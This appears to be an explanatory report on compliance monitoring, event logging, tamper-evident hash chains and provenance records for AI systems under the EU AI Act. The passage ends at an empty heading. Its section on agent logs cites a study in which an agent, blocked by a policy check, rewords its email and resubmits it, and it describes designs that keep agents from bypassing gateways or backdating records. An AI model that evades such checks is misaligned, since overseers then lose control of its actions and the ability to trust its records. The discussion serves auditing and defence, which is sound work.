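# Automated compliance monitoring and lifecycle traceability of AI systems

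## What the law requires to be monitored and recorded

Automated compliance monitoring means using software to check whether an AI system meets its legal requirements, both during development and in use. Lifecycle traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records which data, code and components went into a system, what it did in use, and who changed it and when. Monitoring depends on traceability because inaccurate or incomplete records make its checks unreliable. Lawmakers have begun to require both. The most detailed requirements are in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

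### Roles and risk levels

The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. Firms may sell and use high-risk systems only under strict conditions. Limited-risk systems mostly carry disclosure duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and the Act places almost no requirements on the rest. Nearly all the monitoring duties concern high-risk systems.

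A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, regulated under the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, which cover products such as medical devices and toys. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes education, credit scoring, law enforcement and recruitment. The Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. Suppose a company develops a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and sells it to employers. The company is the provider, the organisation that develops a system (or has it developed) and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Each employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work.

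The Act exempts Annex III systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, but according to the law firm Cooley, providers who rely on the exemption must still register the system in an EU database. A ranking program is unlikely to qualify, because the Act always treats an Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk.

### The requirements and the assessment

Articles 9 to 15 contain the substance of what a high-risk system must satisfy.

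| Article | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the exercise throughout the system's life. |
| 10, data | Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. |
| 11, technical documentation | Before the system goes on sale the provider must write a file showing how it meets the requirements, and must then keep that file current. |
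| 12, record-keeping | The system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. |
| 13, information for deployers | Deployers must be able to interpret the output, and must receive instructions that set out the system's capabilities and limits. |
| 14, human oversight | People must be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes overriding its output or stopping it. |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system must reach an appropriate level of each and perform consistently throughout its life. |

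Before sale, the provider must put the system through a conformity assessment to show that it meets these requirements. Under Article 43, the providers of most Annex III systems, including the CV-screening system, do this themselves, without an outside inspector. The provider checks its quality management system, examines the technical documentation, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. (Some biometric systems need an independent body, and products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own product law.) Self-assessment makes the records more important, because an authority that asks questions two years later will have no independent inspector's report and will have to start from whatever the provider and the employers kept.

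### Duties that continue after release

A conformity assessment describes a system at one moment. Several other articles oblige somebody to keep records and keep watching afterwards.

Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures. These must cover, among other things, which tests the provider runs before, during and after development and how often, how it manages data, how it keeps records, how it monitors the system after release and how it reports serious incidents. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Smaller firms may use simplified documentation. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the 2026 amendments, which extend such relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small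 or medium-sized enterprise.

The minimum retention period for logs is much shorter. The provider and deployer must each keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. An investigator who arrives after a year could therefore find a complete account of how the provider designed the program but no record of how it ranked a particular applicant.

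Under Article 26, the employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, and make sure that the input data it controls suit the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system's operation on the basis of those instructions and, where relevant, tell the provider what it finds. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities.

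Post-market monitoring, under Article 72, is the most demanding of these duties. According to the amended text on the European Commission's page *Article 72*, the provider's monitoring system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout the system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with the requirements summarised in the table above. Where relevant, the analysis must include interaction with other AI systems, such as an automated interview tool that uses the CV ranking as input. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the duty does not cover the sensitive operational data of police and other law-enforcement deployers.

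"Continuous compliance" covers more than continuous performance. The CV-screening program might rank applicants as accurately as ever and still stop complying, because employers have begun using it for kinds of job that its instructions don't cover, or because recruiters have stopped looking at the applications it ranks lowest. Accuracy statistics would show neither problem. The provider may also see every score the program produces without learning who was good at the job, because the employer holds that information. Article 72 provides for deployers to supply data but does not itself oblige them to, and Article 26 requires them to pass on only what is relevant from their own monitoring. A provider that wants regular outcome data will probably have to require it in the sales contract.

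All this must follow a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation, so the provider has to write it before the first sale. Legislators originally wanted the Commission to set the plan's contents in a binding act. As the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission must now issue guidance with a template instead, but providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan. Makers of certain regulated products may add the AI elements to their existing monitoring systems and plans instead of creating separate ones. Banks and insurers may do the same for the credit and insurance uses in Annex III.

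### When the duties apply

The requirements for high-risk systems do not yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems under Annex III, including CV screening;
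- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into the regulated products of Annex I.

The guidance on the monitoring plan, which includes a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duty applies to Annex III providers. Most providers will have to start building their monitoring systems before the template is available.

Much of what researchers and software vendors have written about the Act predates the amendment and gives 2 August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems. That was the deadline for Annex III systems, and the date is still correct for some other parts of the Act, such as most of the transparency rules. The duties have changed much less than the deadlines. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, describes the underlying obligations on risk management, documentation and conformity assessment as unchanged.

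Systems already on the market get further relief. According to Cooley, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays materially the same. A CV-screening program first sold in the autumn of 2027 could therefore remain outside the regime. The exemption may not last long for software that its makers retrain every few months, because a significant change in design triggers the full duties. Cooley gives a final date of 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities are to use.

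### Harmonised standards and EN 18286

Article 15 requires a provider's program to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify that level. Technical standards are supposed to set it. These include harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request.

The Commission first sends a request to the European standards organisations, here CEN and CENELEC (the European Committee for Standardisation and its electrotechnical counterpart). Experts from industry, academia and civil society draft the text in the organisations' joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Commission officials attend some of the meetings as observers but do not write the text. Once the standards organisations have adopted a standard, the Commission reviews it against the law. If the review is positive, the Commission adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference in the EU's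 Official Journal, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Under Article 40(1), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, systems that conform to a standard cited in the Journal are presumed to conform to the requirements in question, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The Commission says in its answers to common questions about standards that, in practice, this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which must show that the system does not comply. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the legal requirements.

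Nobody has to use a harmonised standard. A provider may demonstrate compliance by other means, but then it carries the burden itself.

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission made the request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and the Council cited the delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

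The first standard to be completed is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cites the standard, took effect on 14 October 2026. The Parliament's research service confirms the October publication and reports that the other standards were still in development as of its update.

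CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes a standard that gives providers in any sector a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation, and helps them above all with Article 17. The Commission's request placed post-market monitoring processes under the same heading. The standard is useful to the CV-screening company, but it covers less than the announcement ("This standard changes everything") might suggest. It concerns how an organisation runs its work, and does not establish that a particular program is accurate or that its training data represent the people who apply for jobs. Its legal effect is also uncertain. Article 40(1), in the wording above, attaches the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. How much of a presumption a quality management standard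 can provide by itself is therefore less clear than the general description of harmonised standards implies.

Buyers should also distinguish EN 18286 from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems to which many firms are already certified. The Commission requested a new European standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

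### Facts, thresholds and judgements

How much of this work software can do depends on the kind of duty. Compliance with some duties depends on a fact that a machine can record, with others on a quantity that a program can compare with a threshold, and with others on a question that a person has to judge. The CV-screening company's duties include an example of each.

Compliance with the duty to keep logs for six months depends on facts that can be recorded. If the program writes an entry each time it ranks an application, a script can check every night whether last March's entries still exist. This check requires no legal interpretation, but it does not show whether the entries are correct.

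Article 15 requires the provider to declare, in the instructions for use, the system's level of accuracy and the metric used to measure it. For example, the company might measure how often the program's shortlist agrees with that of experienced recruiters, and declare 90%. Each month, recruiters would re-read a sample of applications and a monitoring tool would compute the agreement, with a result of 86% setting off an alarm. The tool makes this comparison automatically, but the Act supplies no figure, so the company had to choose the 90%. It also chose to measure agreement with recruiters, who may have prejudices of their own. If the tool reports "compliant with Article 15", this means only that the measured accuracy stayed above a threshold that someone chose.

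Assessing human oversight under Article 14 requires judgement. If the logs show recruiters accepting the program's shortlist in 98 cases out of 100, after a few seconds with each, the shortlists may be good, or the recruiters may have stopped thinking, a tendency that Article 14 calls automation bias. The figures are relevant to whether people can oversee the system "effectively", but more logging cannot settle the question. Somebody has to look at how the recruiters work, what they could have noticed and what was at stake for the applicants, and then decide.

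Requirements can move between these categories. If a future harmonised standard set a minimum accuracy for recruitment software, or a test of whether data are "sufficiently representative", a provider could check automatically what it must now justify by argument. A committee would have made the judgement in advance for every system in scope, which makes the committee's membership and transparency more important. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the standard-setting process more open.

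## How event logs are made, protected and read

A nightly script can confirm that a system's log entries still exist, but the entries help an investigator only if the provider built the system to record the right events. Article 12 of the AI Act governs that design choice. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime, so the provider must build it to write the log itself, without staff making entries by hand.

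### The events that Article 12 covers

The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events relevant to three purposes that it names. For most of these systems, it does not list the fields to record.

- The log must help people identify situations in which the program may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, meaning a change that nobody planned in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Relevant events include the installation of a new model version and a run of applications unlike those in the training data.
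- It must support the software company's post-market monitoring, so the program should record its scores in a form that somebody can later compare with repayments.
- It must help the bank monitor the program in use, which calls for a record of errors and of cases in which a loan officer departed from the recommendation.

The level of traceability has to be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", so two companies selling similar programs could justify keeping quite different logs.

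Logs of remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a street with a watchlist, must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Images that led to no match need not be logged. Omitting them keeps most passers-by out of the log, but an investigator who has only the required fields cannot count the wanted people the system missed.

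### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 12 requires systems to be able to log events. Articles 19 and 26(6) use nearly the same words to require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*; European Commission, *Article 26*). The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may have to be longer. Other laws, "in particular" the law on personal data, can override both articles.

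Each organisation has to keep only the logs it controls, and where the software runs largely determines which logs those are. If the bank installs the scoring program on its own servers, the software company may hold no logs. If the company runs the program as an online service, it may hold most of the logs, and the bank will need a contract that gives it access. Banks and other financial institutions under EU governance rules must also keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so they have to consider that law too when deciding how long to keep the logs.

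### What the draft standards add

Two draft standards give more detail than "relevant" and "appropriate". ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, covers logging in AI systems. The European prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act. On 5 June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 had gone to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, also lists a final draft of ISO/IEC 24970.

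According to its catalogue entry, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) is due to be published on 30 May 2027. The European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 should follow two weeks later. If these dates hold, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to use the standards before their duties begin. Following prEN 18229-1 will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a non-binding guide to record-keeping.

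The draft international standard *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires the provider to consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which of them are relevant and which to record. The technical documentation must justify the criteria for these decisions, the precision of the timestamps and any limits on memory or storage. It must also specify how the system handles failures such as a full log memory. This matters because a log that silently stops or overwrites its oldest entries can look complete to a later reader.

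VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarizes the draft, which lists three sources of log entries: normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The entries should contain error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Much of this list concerns software failures. If a program works as designed but refuses a loan because of a mistaken income figure, it produces no error code. The provider therefore needs a record of ordinary outcomes too, and the draft includes the outcome of a user's request as a trigger for logging.

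The European draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. If the bank's program normally receives fresh credit-bureau data each night, a night without new data is an event. The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs enough of how the system functioned for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log without model versions would fail this test, even if it contained every score. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must arrange for logs to last until people can identify the harm and attribute it, which may take much longer than six months.

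Since nobody can foresee every useful event, the European draft has a clause on continually reassessing what to log. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide from the appliedAI Institute, describes a practical way to begin. For each risk, the compliance team asks the developers whether existing logs would reveal the events that lead to it. If not, the team defines new events, weighs the cost of logging them, and sets their frequency and format.

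### Two log records, field by field

The table shows two invented records, one for a loan decision and one for an action by an AI agent, a program that is built on a language model and can call tools such as databases and email. Several fields contain a hash, a short code computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a small edit gives a different one, so the log can use a hash to identify a document without including a copy of it.

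| Field | Loan decision | Agent's tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Record 2 | Task T-90, event 5, following event 4 |
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 UTC | 14 March 2028, 11:05:31 UTC |
| Model version | Scoring model 4.1, hash of the model file | Language model version, hash of the agent's instructions |
| Input reference | Application A-7731, hash of the form as scored | Customer message M-204, hash of the text |
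| Retrieved documents | Credit-bureau report, reference and hash | Loan agreement L-118, pages 2 and 3, hash |
| Tool call | None | Send email: recipient, hash of the message |
| Output | Score of 52 out of 100 | Email containing a repayment schedule |
| Policy decision | Rule R-12 (approve at 50 or above): recommend approval | Rule E-3 (outside addresses need approval): hold |
| Human action | Officer 31 refused the loan at 10:58:40; reason given, "income not verified" | Employee 58 approved the email at 11:09:02 |
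| Result | Refusal letter sent | Email sent at 11:09:03 |
| Previous record's hash | Hash of record 1 | Hash of event 4 |

In both cases the system writes the record when the case closes, so that the record can include the human action. A system could instead write separate records for the score and the officer's decision, as long as a shared identifier links them. A reader can trace the model version back to the training run and its data if the provider kept signed records of those.

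An agent's log is harder to get right because a single task involves many steps. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. A policy check blocked its first attempt, and the agent reworded the message and obtained human approval for the second version. If the log contains only the query and the final email, a reader can't tell a run with no blocked attempt from a retry that got around the rule. The paper also distinguishes recording that an action occurred from recording enough to reconstruct it. The entry "database queried", without the query and the answer, records only that the action occurred.

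*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes an event format with 18 fields. They include the event that led to the current one, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acted, the scope of its permission, the decision that allowed or denied the action, and a hash of whatever the action changed. A separate recorder assigns the authoritative time, so the agent cannot backdate its own actions.

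### How a hash chain exposes a later edit

Anyone with write access to an ordinary database can alter an old entry and leave no trace. The usual protection is a hash chain. Each record stores the hash of the record before it, and the logging program computes the record's own hash from its contents and that earlier hash.

In a toy version simple enough to check by hand, a record's hash is the last two digits of 7 × (previous hash) + (score). Three applicants score 71, 52 and 80, and the first record uses 0 as the previous hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which cover the whole record and for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

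| Record | Score | Previous hash | Calculation | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 00 | 7 × 0 + 71 = 71 | 71 |
| 2 | 52 | 71 | 7 × 71 + 52 = 549 | 49 |
| 3 | 80 | 49 | 7 × 49 + 80 = 423 | 23 |

Record 2 describes the loan that the program recommended and the officer refused. After the customer complains, an employee changes the score from 52 to 42, below the cut-off of 50, to make the refusal look like the program's advice. A checker recomputes the hash: 7 × 71 + 42 = 539, which gives 39, but the hash stored in the record is 49. The employee could replace the 49 with 39, but record 3 still lists 49 as the previous hash, so the two records would not match.

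The employee could also rewrite record 3. Its hash becomes 53 (7 × 39 + 80 = 353), and the whole chain is consistent again. Only someone who kept a copy of the original final hash, 23, can detect the change, so the bank should regularly send its latest hash to somebody outside its control, such as an auditor. With that copy, the auditor can also detect the deletion of the newest records, which leaves a shorter but valid chain.

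Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels: none, append-only storage (which prevents deletion and reordering), hash chains, and digital signatures. A signature lets an outsider verify who signed a record, but an outside copy is still needed because a bank that holds the signing key can rewrite a record and sign it again.

### Missing and false entries

A hash chain protects a record only after the program has written it. If the program never logs the second application, the third becomes record 2 and the chain has no gap. If the program originally writes the wrong score, 42, the chain preserves that error.

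Rhodes and Kang state these limits as assumptions in their security proof, which holds only if every effect enters the log and the recorder is honest. To make omissions harder, they split the work among four components. A planner proposes an action, a gateway allows or denies it, an effector carries it out and a recorder seals the entry. Only the effector holds the credentials needed to change anything, so an agent that tries to act by another route should have no access. Whether the log is complete then depends on who holds which credentials, and a forgotten administrator password would still leave a way around it.

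A verification program then checks the finished record. It rejects the record if the hash chain is broken, an action lacks permission, or a change follows a denial. In one of Rhodes and Kang's examples, an agent retrieves share prices and an attacker later replaces them in the record with a different series, which does not match the stored hash of the input. In their tests, the program rejected both altered records and actions that bypassed the gateway. Rhodes and Kang work for AlphaBitCore and tested an early prototype on a single machine, so the results show only that the checks work against attacks the designers anticipated.

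### What the new designs cost

Speed and storage do not look like serious obstacles to logging. Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by Aegis, software that sits between an agent and its tools, decides whether to allow each call, and produces signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Rhodes and Kang measured an added delay of about 2.7 milliseconds on a minimal task and 4.4% extra running time on batches of simultaneous tasks. Their standard eight-event record compressed to about 1.1 kilobytes, so a million such tasks would need about 1.1 gigabytes. Agents that read long documents would need much more, since captured inputs take up most of that space.

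Few organisations have such protection yet. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any protection against tampering. They also cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that found 617 security weaknesses, 44% of them critical. The scan is indirect evidence about logging because it did not examine whether the projects could support an audit, but a tool that accepts unchecked input from a language model is a poor source of trustworthy records.

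Many companies already collect traces of their software for debugging, often with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that represents each step as a timed "span" and links the spans into a tree. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) propose reusing these traces as legal evidence. Their platform adds the results of safety checks, computes SHA-256 hashes, and assembles packages of evidence for Articles 12, 14, 19, 26(6) and 50 of the AI Act. Naik and colleagues, who work at Algen.AI, describe an architecture but report no experiment. The approach could save a bank from building a second logging system. However, the platform only labels evidence with an article of the Act, so an approval filed under Article 14 shows that somebody clicked "approve" but does not show whether the oversight was effective.

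Some evidence survives even without logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the words each agent generates, so that someone with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a joint text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. That might give an investigator a lead, but it is too unreliable to establish fault. The method also cannot show whether an agent followed a rule or repair an altered record.

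### Why a complete log does not settle legality

An investigator who receives the refused customer's complaint would check the hash chain against an outside copy, find the record, confirm that version 4.1 was the version on the market, and follow the references to the application and the bureau report. These steps may establish exactly what happened. Some rules can then be tested automatically. For a rule such as "every email to an outside address needs prior approval", Nian and colleagues distinguish three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or there is too little information in the record to tell. They prove that the result is always undecidable if no relevant entry contains a field required to check the rule. A bank that never records approvals therefore cannot determine whether its agent followed this rule, however many emails it keeps.

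Even a clear "complied" result covers only the rule as written. The loan record shows that the program scored the applicant at 52 and recommended approval, and that officer 31 refused the loan, but not whether "income not verified" was the officer's real reason or whether the officer would have asked a different applicant for the same proof. A comparison of thousands of records might show that the cut-off of 50 excludes one group far more often than another. Whether the bank can lawfully justify that difference depends on its purpose, its alternatives and discrimination law, none of which the program can observe.

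### Detailed logs and data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it only as long as they need it. Good logging favours collecting more data and keeping it longer. To replay an agent's task, Rhodes and Kang's verifier needs the documents and tool responses that the agent received, which at a bank would include incomes, debts and private messages. The logs also contain data about staff. Recording how many seconds each officer spends on an application helps to detect careless oversight, but it is also workplace surveillance.

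Hash chains make deletion harder, because erasing a name from an old record breaks the chain. Engineers can avoid this by storing personal data outside the log and keeping only a reference and a hash in the chain. The bank can then delete the application form on schedule and leave the chain intact. A plain hash protects a salary or a date of birth poorly, because an attacker can hash every plausible value and look for a match. Engineers can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation and later destroying the key. The hashed evidence packages that Naik and colleagues say do not invade privacy give no protection if the trace also contains the original prompt.

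Once the bank deletes the form, it can no longer reconstruct the decision from its own files, although if it has kept the key, it can check whether a copy the customer produces is genuine. Replacing names with codes carries less risk to the evidence, but the data remain personal as long as somebody holds the list linking codes to people, and the bank needs that list to answer complaints. Other measures limit who sees the data and how much accumulates. The ISO/IEC draft allows logging frequency to vary, for example by rising during a cyberattack, and VDE's summary describes rules on who may read, write or delete entries.

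Data-protection law can also require logs. Swiss rules require some organisations to log their processing of personal data. According to the Swiss data-protection authority (FDPIC), these organisations must keep the logs for at least a year, separately from the system that processes the data. They may use the logs only to review compliance with data-protection rules or to safeguard and restore the security of the data, so a company could not reuse them to improve its product.

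These measures don't determine how long a European bank should keep its loan records. The blog datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats six months as a "legal baseline", and when another law also sets a retention period, the appliedAI Institute advises keeping logs for the longer of the two. That advice works when the other law sets a minimum, but personal-data law more often limits storage. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act make an exception for personal-data law, so a specific rule on deletion could shorten the six months. The GDPR's general principle on storage sets no period, and the AI Act's minimum is itself a reason to keep the data for six months.

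After six months the bank can no longer rely on that simple justification and must show that a longer period is both "appropriate" to credit scoring and necessary under the GDPR. Discrimination may become visible only after years of decisions, so there is reason to keep some records, though perhaps not every customer's bank statements. A program can delete each field on the chosen date, but the bank's lawyers and data-protection officer must choose the dates and be ready to defend them to a regulator.

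## Tracing a model back to its data, code and components

A log entry can identify the model version that ranked a job application. To find out why that version ranks people as it does, an investigator has to know how the provider made it. Annex IV of the AI Act therefore requires the technical documentation to describe where the training data came from, how the provider cleaned them, and which pre-trained models it took from other firms. The Act prescribes no format. If a dataset turns out to be faulty, a sentence such as "trained on historical applications" is of little use because it does not identify the files. Provenance records hold the same history in a form that a program can search.

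### What to record from dataset to release

Suppose the company behind the CV-screening program starts from a base model, a general-purpose language model that another firm has published, and trains it further on past job applications. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

| Step | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
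|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Version, hash, source, licence, collection date | The file behind a familiar name may have changed since training. |
| Cleaning | Code version, settings, hashes of the data before and after | Nobody can tell whether a group of applicants disappeared at this stage. |
| Base model | Publisher, exact version, hash, licence | The company cannot match a newly discovered flaw in the base model to its own products. |
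| Training run | Code, settings, software libraries, hardware, hashes of inputs and resulting weights | Nothing connects the weights to the data. |
| Evaluation | Hash of the weights tested, test data, test code, results | The declared accuracy may belong to another version. |
| Packaged weights | Hash of each file, any compression, signature | A corrupted or altered file looks like the original. |
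| Released version | Version number, package hash, date, customers | The company cannot find the employers who use a faulty version. |

The cleaning record contains the hash of the cleaned data, and the training record lists the same hash as an input, so a program can connect the two steps even if somebody has renamed the file. Matching hashes also reveals missing links. For example, companies often compress a model's weights after testing to make it cheaper to run, which produces a new file with a new hash. If no record links the two files, the test results apply only to the original model, which employers don't use.

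A matching hash shows that two files are identical, and a digital signature also shows who vouches for them. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. A program computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. An attestation is a signed statement about a step, for example that a certain version of the training code turned data with one hash into weights with another. Like a hash chain, a signature exposes later changes but not mistakes in the original entry.

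### Atlas: attestations written by the training system

One remedy is to have software write the attestations while the work runs. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) describe such a system, which they built at Intel Labs.

In Atlas, the CV-screening company is an artifact producer, the term for anyone who creates datasets or models. It may rent computers from a machine-learning service provider and download the base model from a hub, a site that stores and distributes models. A transparency service keeps the records, verifiers check them, and model users run the model or build on it. The design assumes that the transparency service, the verifiers and the users are honest, but that the producer, the service provider and the hub may cheat. For instance, the service provider might skip part of the training to save money, or the company might leave a dataset off its list.

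Atlas records a training run as follows:

1. A program called the attestation client runs beside the training program and hashes every file that goes in or comes out.
2. The training takes place in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the processor encrypts and isolates, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter what happens there. The hardware also measures the software running inside it.
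3. When the run ends, the client puts the file hashes, the settings and the hardware's measurements into an attestation, and signs it with a key generated inside the protected environment.
4. The client includes the hashes of the attestations for the run's inputs. The fine-tuning record thus leads back to the cleaning record, and from there to the original data.
5. The client sends the attestation to a log that accepts additions but exposes any later change. The log is a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. Changing any entry changes that final hash, and about 20 hashes are enough to confirm that one entry belongs to a log of a million.

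A verifier checks the signatures and compares the file hashes with known good values. It then examines the hardware-backed record of how each step ran and follows the chain back as far as its own rules require. It can reject a model if someone omitted a step, ran the steps in the wrong order or used an unauthorised operator.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested the Atlas prototype on two fine-tuning jobs. One adapted BERT, an older language model, and covered the whole path from the pre-trained model to deployment. The other trained versions of the BGE reranker, which sorts texts by their relevance to a query, on two base models, Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Atlas recorded the settings and progress of each version. It added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly because of the time spent writing records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel processing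 cut it by up to half.

The researchers call these measurements preliminary and do not break them down by model. The measurements suggest that keeping such records is practical for a firm fine-tuning a modest model, but they are weak evidence about large models. The prototype's hardware protection covered the main processor but not the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI training, and the prototype could not yet coordinate records across many machines. For convenience, the researchers put the verification software in the same component as the attestation client, which runs on the service provider's system. A real deployment would need to separate them, since the service provider is one of the parties Atlas is supposed to check.

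The chain also covers only what happens after tracking starts. Spoczynski and colleagues list false declarations by producers as a threat and rely on input tracking to expose them. That works for files that enter through the tracked system. If the company merged a purchased dataset with its own before the first tracked step and labelled the result "customer data", every later hash would be correct, and none would reveal the purchased data.

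### Bills of materials and model signing

Many buyers want an inventory of an AI system, but few want its full training history. The software industry already has a kind of inventory called the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a program. A bill of materials for AI adds models and datasets to the list. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX lists a model as a component and attaches its licence, documentation and links. SPDX can also state relationships such as "trained on" and "tested on" between a model and a dataset, which makes it well suited to tracing.

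In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published guidance on the minimum elements of an AI bill of materials in cooperation with the European Commission. The elements fall into seven groups: the bill itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. For a model, they include its hash, licence and lineage, such as the base model behind a fine-tuned one. For a dataset, they include its origin, hash, licence and sensitivity. However, no separate element links each dataset to the model trained on it. If a product contains several models, its supplier could therefore list every dataset without showing the buyer which model used which dataset.

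The G7 guidance is voluntary, and the group notes that a bill of materials is not enough without tools that use it, such as vulnerability scanners. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), suggests following the guidance could help with some AI Act obligations. The French agency ANSSI, in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), expects the document to change as the technology does.

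A broader document followed on 29 July, when the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and its partners from other countries updated their baseline for all software, including AI. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds each component's hash and licence and the author's signature to the earlier list, but leaves elements specific to AI out of scope. It also cites the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which is binding and requires makers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. That duty concerns software components, so a maker could fulfil it without listing any training data.

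Model signing deals with the narrower problem of checking that the file a customer downloads is the one the publisher released. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains the usual method. A program hashes every file in the model's package and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs. The customer's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature before loading the model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for this, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model hub Kaggle has also integrated the format.

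The format accepts several kinds of key, including certificates that publishers issue to themselves. A customer who checks a signature made with one of these certificates learns only that the holder of some key signed the files, and needs another way to identify that holder. Even a signature from a well-known firm gives no information about the training data unless the signed package includes a provenance record.

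### What publishers actually document

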